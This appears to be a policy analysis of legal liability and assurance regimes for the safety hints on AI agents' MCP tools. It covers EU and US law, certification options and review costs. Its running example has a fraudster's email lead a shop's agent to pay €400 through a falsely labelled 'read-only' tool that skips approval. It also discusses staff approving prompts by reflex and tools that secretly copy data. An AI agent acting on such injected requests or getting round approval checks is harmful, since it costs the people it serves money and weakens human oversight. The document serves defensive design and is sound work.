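The Cyber Resilience Act applies to far more tools because it covers ordinary software. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which the law firm CMS describes as any software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. The Act applies only if the product can connect to a device or network and its maker supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

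A refund server that a company sells, and that shops install on their own machines, fits this definition. If the maker runs the server itself, the Act covers it as remote processing when it belongs to a product that the same maker supplies and that would lose a function without it. For example, if the shop's staff install the maker's till app and the app needs the server, the Act covers both. A maker that offers only a web address for other companies' clients to connect to probably supplies a service that the Act does not cover. The Commission issued guidance on such cases on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Noerr, it addresses which software as a service is in scope.

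By default, the maker assesses its own product, signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. Some categories need more.

| Category | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most apps and, probably, most tool servers | By the maker |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems | By the maker if it follows recognised standards in full; otherwise by a third party |
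| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that run software containers | By a third party |
| Critical | Smartcards, gateways for smart meters | EU certification if the Commission requires it; otherwise as for class II |

The category depends on the product's core function, and no category covers moving money or deleting files on an agent's behalf. A server that can empty a shop's bank account would probably stay in the default category, even though one that mainly stores passwords would be in class I. Makers of open-source products in the "important" categories may also assess their own products if they publish their technical documentation.

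The law has no rule on read-only hints. It comes closest by requiring makers to assess security risks and ship products with secure default settings. An authority could argue that a refund tool is insecure by default if its label causes clients to skip approval. The maker could answer that someone else built the client and designed it to skip approval for tools with that label.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EU Cyber Resilience Act's rules for assessment bodies have applied since 11 June 2026, and its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026. The rest, including the security requirements, applies from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that a substantial modification can trigger new duties, which matters for makers that update their tools every week.

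### Defective software and lost data

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets injured people claim compensation from a product's maker without proving that the maker was careless. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's computer or on a remote server. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, which still governs older products.

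Suppose a tool that finds duplicate photos is labelled read-only but also deletes photos. A client runs it without asking, and a family loses ten years of pictures. The directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, so the family could claim the cost of recovering the pictures. The family would have to prove that the tool was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The label would help their case, because a court must consider how the maker presented a product, including its labelling, when deciding whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

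A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the maker fails to do so. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The maker can rebut either presumption. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could trigger the second presumption.

The directive does not help most businesses. Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for property used exclusively for work. A shop that loses €400 through a false label has no claim under the directive.

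The European laws also differ in how they treat open-source software. The AI Act's exception depends on the licence, while treatment under the other two laws depends on whether the maker supplies the software commercially.

| Tool | AI Act, Article 25(4), if part of a high-risk system | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's closed-source server, installed by the user | Covered | Covered | Covered |
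| Company's open-source server that promotes its paid service | Exempt | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Hobbyist's open-source server, with no revenue | Exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company's closed-source remote server, with nothing to install | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

### American law on deceptive claims

The United States has no general federal law on software safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

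The FTC has used this power against sellers of website seals. In 2010 it accused ControlScan of giving websites seals such as "Verified Secure" after little or no checking. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, whose seal did badly in Edelman's study, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. A platform that put a "verified" mark on tools it had never reviewed could expect similar action from the FTC.

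Cases about self-declaration are closer to MCP's hints. American companies could join the Safe Harbor programme by declaring that they followed its privacy principles when handling European data. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC acted against dozens of companies that falsely claimed membership in Safe Harbor or its successor. The FTC could likewise hold tool makers to the hints they choose to set.

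Deception is harder to prove because software reads the hint and the customer may never see it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the client displayed "read-only" on a settings page, or if the maker repeated the claim in its advertising. The FTC could also call the practice unfair, which doesn't require a misleading statement but does require substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid.

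Customers cannot sue under Section 5, but many state consumer laws let them sue, though some don't let businesses do so. Courts have occasionally held certifiers liable too. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal. She had to prove that the publisher had been careless. A shop would have a harder case, because courts are generally more reluctant to award damages for financial loss than for injuries.

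The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, but they would not bind anyone by themselves. NIST wants industry to lead the work, with support for open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reported deadlines for public participation in March and April 2026. If this work produced an agreed definition of "read-only", a court could still use it to decide what a careful maker should have done.

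### A €400 refund, under each law

Suppose a company runs a remote refund tool that one of its programmers has mistakenly marked read-only. A fraudster emails a European shop, and the shop's agent pays out €400 because the client skips the approval prompt for tools marked read-only. The fraudster disappears, and the shop looks for somebody else to cover the loss.

| Law | Who could be answerable | What somebody would have to prove | Could the shop recover €400 under it? |
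|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Probably nobody | That the support agent was a high-risk system | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | The maker, if the server belongs to a covered product | A breach of the security requirements | No, the authority would collect a fine |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, on these facts | A defect that injured a person or damaged private property or data | No |
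| Section 5, if US law applies | The maker, or a platform that falsely claimed to have checked the tool | A misleading claim that mattered, or an unfair practice | Not by suing under it |
| National contract or negligence law | The maker, and possibly the client's developer or a certifier | A broken promise or carelessness that caused the loss | Possibly |

The shop has a realistic chance of compensation only in the last row, and the evidence could be hard to gather. The shop must first show that the hint was false when the agent made the call. The maker may have corrected it that afternoon, so the shop needs a record of the tool list that its client received.

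It must then show that the false hint caused the payment. If the owner had switched off approval for every tool, a correct hint would have changed nothing. Even if the client would have asked for approval, the maker could argue that staff would have approved the refund anyway. The maker could support this argument with a log showing that staff had approved each of the last 300 prompts within two seconds.

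The maker's best defence may come from MCP's specification, which requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maker could say that it never promised the hint was correct. The shop could reply that it installed the server because it trusted the company, and that the maker must have known clients commonly use the hint to skip prompts. The same passage could count against the client's developer if the client skipped the prompt without giving the shop a say in whether to trust the server.

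The maker's contract may also exclude or cap its liability for mistakes. Such a clause would rarely protect a maker that deliberately set the hint falsely, but the shop would have to prove intent, and the code looks the same whether the false hint was deliberate or a mistake.

Few shops would pursue €400 this far. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. The shop wouldn't need a lawyer to use it, but would still have to explain tool hints to a judge. A large customer could avoid much of the argument with a contract in which the maker promises that any tool it marks read-only changes no data and moves no money, and agrees to repay the losses if one does.

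## Assurance regimes compared

Few shops would sue over a lost €400, so it matters more who checks the refund tool's label before the money goes. There are at least six ways to organise that check. The record of devices, audits and directories suggests five tests for comparing them:

- Does it catch a false low label? A maker that declares its device class I never meets the notified body that could object.
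- Who bears the cost? Many tools are free, so even a €150 fee would put some makers off.
- Can it cope with the number of tools? Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public MCP tools by February 2026, up from about 4,900 thirteen months earlier.
- Does it survive change? A remote server can run new code an hour after an assessor has approved it.
- Is the assessor independent? False reports fell by about 80% in the Gujarat experiment, where plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

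### Self-declaration with cautious defaults

In theory, MCP already works this way. It leaves labels unchecked and uses pessimistic defaults when they are missing. This approach costs makers nothing and works for any number of tools.

But the maker of the refund tool can override the defaults by setting one boolean. If an update makes a read-only tool start writing, the label stays the same and the client keeps treating the tool as read-only. The usual harm to users is extra prompts for harmless tools that nobody has labelled, but they occasionally lose money.

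### A public register with random audits

Suppose makers had to enter every tool in a public register under a verified name, with its hints and a one-sentence reason for each hint. Auditors would test randomly chosen tools and remove any with false hints from the register. At two hours per tool, auditing a tenth of Stein's tools each year would take about 35,500 hours, or 22 full-time auditors.

This would give every maker some reason to be careful. It would also measure the share of false labels, which clients could use to decide whether to skip prompts. Publishing the makers' reasons for their labels would help too, because a competitor could object the same day if the refund tool's maker wrote "read-only because it just sends a request".

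The drawback is the delay in catching false labels. If auditors test a tenth of the tools each year, a false label lasts ten years on average, although auditors could test popular tools more often. Penalties also deter only makers with something to lose, which excludes many hobbyists and thieves.

### Certification by the platform

A platform can act on a failed check faster than anyone else because it controls the client. If OpenAI or Anthropic finds that a listed refund tool carries a false read-only hint, it can make its client require approval the same day. A platform can also check tools without charging their makers.

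However, a platform has its own interests in the outcome, and its certificate applies only within its own directory. If three platforms list the same refund tool, each will review it under its own definitions, while a tool that users add by typing in its address gets no review.

### Central assessors for the most dangerous tools

This regime would apply the Gujarat rules, with random assignment of assessors and fixed fees, only to dangerous tools. Platforms or tool makers would pay into a central fund. An assessor could then spend a whole day on the refund tool.

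An assessor can cut the connection halfway through a call to test what happens when the server pays a refund but its reply gets lost. The agent may try again and pay twice. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the idempotent hint marks a call as safe to repeat but provides no key by which the server could recognise the repeat.

Such a review would be the most independent and thorough of the six, but only for the tools that reach an assessor. If the maker declares the refund tool read-only, the tool falls outside the top class and isn't reviewed. The regime therefore needs an entry test that the maker doesn't control. Payment providers could supply one by refusing to give uncertified tools the key that a server needs to issue refunds.

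### Classification by the deploying organisation

The shop knows things about its tools that no outside assessor does, such as whether it can recover a mistaken refund. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing each deployed agent. The same product poses a different risk in a sandbox with read-only credentials than with credentials for a live system. The shop can also set its own limits, such as the €50 cap on refunds.

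But most shops lack the skill to test tools, and if 500 shops tested them separately, they would repeat one another's work. A shop also can't control other organisations' agents. If its agent asks a courier's agent to compensate a customer, the courier's agent may call a tool that the shop has never seen. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents of several organisations interact. In the second kind, the available controls depend increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure.

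### Fixed classes for each type of tool

A public body or standards body could publish a list of tool types and give each a fixed risk class, as the FDA does for medical devices. Every tool that issues refunds, for example, would then need approval.

Hsu and colleagues have drafted something similar for banks. They rank 12 classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents, mainly by how hard the action is to undo. The order lookup would be in the first class, the note tool in the fifth ("write internal") and the refund tool in the ninth ("move funds").

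The code tool has no single place on such a list because it can perform almost any of the actions listed. This problem is common, as Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and early 2026. A browser tool can read a page with one click and buy something with the next. If its class were fixed, either the purchase would go through without a prompt or both clicks would require one.

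The maker still chooses the type, so someone has to check that a tool listed as "looks up an order" does only that. The list would also need frequent updates, since the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, too fast for a committee that meets twice a year.

### The shop's four tools under each regime

The table shows who would check each tool if its maker had labelled it honestly.

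| Regime | Order lookup | Note tool | Refund tool | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious defaults | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Register and random audits | An auditor, if drawn | An auditor, if drawn | An auditor, if drawn | An auditor, if drawn |
| Platform | Software, sometimes staff | Software, sometimes staff | Software and staff, if the platform accepts such tools | Software and staff |
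| Central assessors | Nobody | Nobody | An assigned assessor | An assigned assessor, who tests the sandbox |
| Deploying organisation | The shop, with a login that can only read | The shop, with a few trial notes | The shop, with a cap on refunds | The shop, with its own sandbox |
| Fixed classes | The body sets the class; nobody checks the tool | The same | The same | The same, in the highest class |

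If the refund tool instead carries a false read-only hint, central assessors never see it and random audits probably miss it for years. The platform's software may also miss it if the tool's name and description are vague, which leaves the shop's cap as the only control that works regardless of the label.

| Regime | Catches a false low label | Who bears the cost | Copes with the number of tools | Survives change | Independent assessor |
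|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious defaults | No | Users | Yes | No | None |
| Register and random audits | Some, after a delay | Whoever funds the register | Yes | Partly, as later audits test later versions | Yes, if makers can't choose the auditor |
| Platform | Often, if the description is accurate | Platform | Yes, with software | Partly, by comparing tool lists | Of the maker, but with interests of its own |
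| Central assessors | Only in tools that reach them | Platforms or makers | Only for a small top class | Only with a new test after each change | Yes |
| Deploying organisation | Rarely, but limits reduce the loss | Deployer | No, because each deployer starts again | Limits do, test results don't | Yes |
| Fixed classes | Only if somebody checks the type | The body and whoever checks | Yes, until new types appear | The class does, but the tool may change type | For the rules, not for the choice of type |

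### Three schemes with graded levels

Singapore already combines declaration with outside testing. Its Cyber Security Agency labels smart home devices, such as cameras and door locks, with one to four asterisks. Two recent proposals would grade agents' software in a similar way. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes four levels for "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels for agents at financial institutions.

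| Scheme | Level | Evidence | Who examines or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | Declaration and documents on passwords, vulnerability reports and updates | A laboratory and the agency read them |
| | 2 | The same for every mandatory part of a European standard | A laboratory and the agency read them |
| | 3 | Also secure development, plus scans for known flaws and malware | A laboratory scans the software |
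| | 4 | Also attempts to break into the device | A laboratory attacks it |
| Skills | Unverified | None | Nobody |
| | Declared | Signed statement that the skill's effects stay within a stated list | A signer whom the operator trusts |
| | Tested | Trials with agents that attempt destructive actions | The operator or its delegate |
| | Formal | A proof that a computer can check | An analysis tool |
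| Financial agents | Asserted | The institution's documents and settings | The institution, without running anything |
| | Validated | Tests of the agent in its own environment | The institution |
| | Verified | The same tests | An independent assessor |

Only Singapore's scheme has been in regular use, since October 2020. In *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards*, a presentation for the agency, Lim (2022) defended the mixture as cost-effective because it suits different needs and appetites for risk. The agency's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Scheme Specifications* (2025) allow three to five working days for the Level 3 scans and up to 15 for the Level 4 tests. The laboratory must spend at least four of the Level 4 days on attacks it devises itself.

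Singapore's lower levels now require more than a maker's own declaration. Since April 2025, makers have had to get an approved laboratory to review their declaration before applying, according to the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025), which give no reason for the change. The laboratory reads evidence such as screenshots and process charts but doesn't have to test the device. It only has to confirm at Level 4 that the device really has the protections its maker declared. A maker with a convincing but false screenshot could therefore still get a Level 1 label.

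Makers also choose and hire the laboratory, as device makers do with notified bodies. As one safeguard, the agency reviews the laboratory's assessment and can demand more tests for the higher levels. If a product turns out not to meet its declaration, the agency asks the maker to fix it, or reviews or removes the label.

Other countries do not trust all the levels equally. Finland recognises only Levels 3 and 4 because its own label requires independent tests, according to *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme*. Platforms that wanted to accept one another's checks would face the same problem, since a platform whose staff test every payment tool would have little reason to accept a certificate based on an automated reading of the tool's description.

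Metere's levels, by contrast, determine when a person must approve a call. An unverified skill needs approval for every irreversible action, while a declared skill can take the irreversible actions on its list without approval. "Declared" here means that someone the operator trusts has examined the skill, whereas in Singapore the maker does the declaring. A shop that saw the word on a tool could easily confuse the two meanings.

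A bigger problem for the shop is that if the trusted signer confirmed that the refund tool can move money, Metere's rules would let it pay €400 without a prompt. The statement about the tool would be true, but the shop would have lost its chance to refuse the payment. Checking a tool's label and allowing the tool to run without approval should therefore be separate decisions.

For the tested level, a program compares the log of approved actions with what actually changed. Every change must match a logged action, and vice versa. In Metere's 27,000 simulated runs, the program raised no false alarms in the 5,400 clean runs and caught the fault in each of the other 21,600. But Metere had planted only the four kinds of fault that the comparison is designed to catch. The program compares the action and its target but not the contents, so it would miss a refund on the right order for the wrong amount.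 It would also miss a skill that secretly copies data. Metere calls the formal level aspirational.

Hsu and colleagues circulated their proposal as a working draft in September 2026, and it has yet to be trialled at real institutions. They have not settled who would qualify as an independent assessor. They acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and would therefore disregard any claim made without evidence.

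The draft has two ideas that would be useful for tools. First, an assessment lasts only for a stated period, which is one month in both worked examples, and can lapse early if the agent gets a new model, tool or credential. Second, the draft proposes testing whether human approval works. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. An assessor could also propose an obviously wrong refund to the shop's staff, block the payment and see whether anyone objects.

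### How many hours the reviews would take

Stein's study used an AI model to sort the 177,436 tools by what they do. As a rough estimate, 50.6% read data, 13.4% analyse it and 36.0% act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. People who sorted samples of the same tools chose the same category as the model 81% of the time.

Tools that act make up a larger share of downloads than of all tools. Their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, but a download shows only that somebody installed a server, not which of its tools an agent used.

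The table assumes that a brief review takes two hours, a thorough one takes eight, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. At €75 an hour, a brief review costs €150, as in earlier examples.

| Tools to review | Number | Hours for brief reviews | Reviewers for a year, brief | Reviewers for a year, thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 177,436 | 355,000 | 222 | 887 |
| Those that act (36.0%) | 63,900 | 128,000 | 80 | 319 |
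| Destructive in a broad sense (21%) | 37,300 | 75,000 | 47 | 186 |
| Declared destructive by their makers (3.1%) | 5,500 | 11,000 | 7 | 28 |

The last two rows measure irreversible harm only approximately. The 21% comes from the 40 repositories in which Yao and colleagues listed every tool, and it includes any tool that sends a message. The 3.1% comes from Trofimov and Novikov's census and depends on the makers' own labels, which the reviewers would have to check. The true share is probably between the two.

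Thorough reviews of the broad group would take 186 reviewers, not many fewer than the 222 needed for a brief look at every tool. The top class therefore has to be narrow to save much work. If it covered only tools that move money, permanently delete data or change who has access to a system, and these made up 5% of the total, it would contain 8,900 tools. Reviewing them thoroughly would take 44 reviewers and cost about €5.3 million, or €30 for each tool in Stein's collection. Platforms could afford that more easily than hobbyists.

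Checking updates could take more time than the first reviews. If every tool changed once a month and each change took half an hour to check, the whole collection would need over a million hours of review a year. The 5% group would need about 53,000 hours, or 33 more reviewers.

Tool makers are also getting faster. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, compared with 6% in January 2025. People can't review tools by hand at this pace, so software has to do most of the checking outside the top risk class.

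Reviewers could start with servers published by the companies whose services they connect to, such as PayPal and GitHub. These official servers had 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but accounted for 58% of downloads. Eleven people could briefly review all these tools in a year, but their review would cover few of the tools built to steal.

### A combined design

Several of the regimes fit together well. A standards body would define the types of tool and what each hint means. Makers would declare the type and hints for each version of a tool in a public register. Platforms' software would check the tools declared harmless, and outside auditors would test a random sample of those that passed, including the platforms' own tools. Centrally assigned assessors would review the narrow top class, made up of tools that hold payment keys or similar credentials. Each deploying organisation would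 add its own limits.

These parts depend on a rule that clients treat every unverified tool as high-risk, regardless of its hints. A tool that changed would become unverified until it passed again. Certificates for tools on remote servers would also expire after a short period, such as a month, because clients can't detect code changes there.

At the shop, the order lookup would pass the software check, use a login that can only read orders, and run without prompts. The note tool could do the same with a login that can only add notes. An assigned assessor would test the refund tool, but staff would still approve each refund, and the payment account would enforce the €50 limit. Nobody can certify in advance what the code tool will run, so the assessor would test its sandbox, which the shop would cut off from the internet.

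Device law lets a maker avoid review by declaring the lowest risk class. The rule for unverified tools reverses this incentive, because a tool maker would get the lowest class only by going through review. In the earlier example, the maker of an order-cancelling tool gained €1,000 in sales by falsely labelling it read-only. Under the new rule, the maker would gain nothing from an unchecked label, because clients would ask for approval anyway. An honest maker of a lookup tool would have good reason to pay €150 for a check that brings in the same €1,000.

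A dishonest maker could also pay for the check and hope to pass. If the check missed 17% of false labels, which is the corrected estimate for the program that compares descriptions with code, the maker would gain €170 on average and spend €150, for a profit of €20. If a random audit then had a 10% chance of exposing a tool that had passed, and removal cost the maker €10,000 in sales, the maker would lose another €170 on average, turning the profit into a €150 loss. The check and the audits therefore deter cheating better together than either does alone.

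The design also limits the damage from a bad assessor. If one turned out to be selling certificates, clients could treat every tool it had certified as unverified and start asking for approval again. Mittal similarly argues that callers who trust no attester can still test agents themselves.

The main danger is too many approval prompts. If the order lookup were still unverified when the rule took effect, the shop's staff would get about 300 extra prompts a day. Metere warns that people then approve everything by reflex, and suggests that the software running the agent hold back any change it can undo, so that only irreversible actions need approval. This works for files on the user's own machine but not for a remote order system, where that software can't undo changes.

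Platforms could avoid most of these prompts by checking the official servers before the rule applied to them, and by applying the rule first to tools whose credentials allow payments. Hobbyists would need free access to a software check, or their harmless tools would be at a permanent disadvantage to large companies' tools. The platforms would also have to adopt the rule at about the same time, because a client that asked for approval more often than its competitors would lose users to them.
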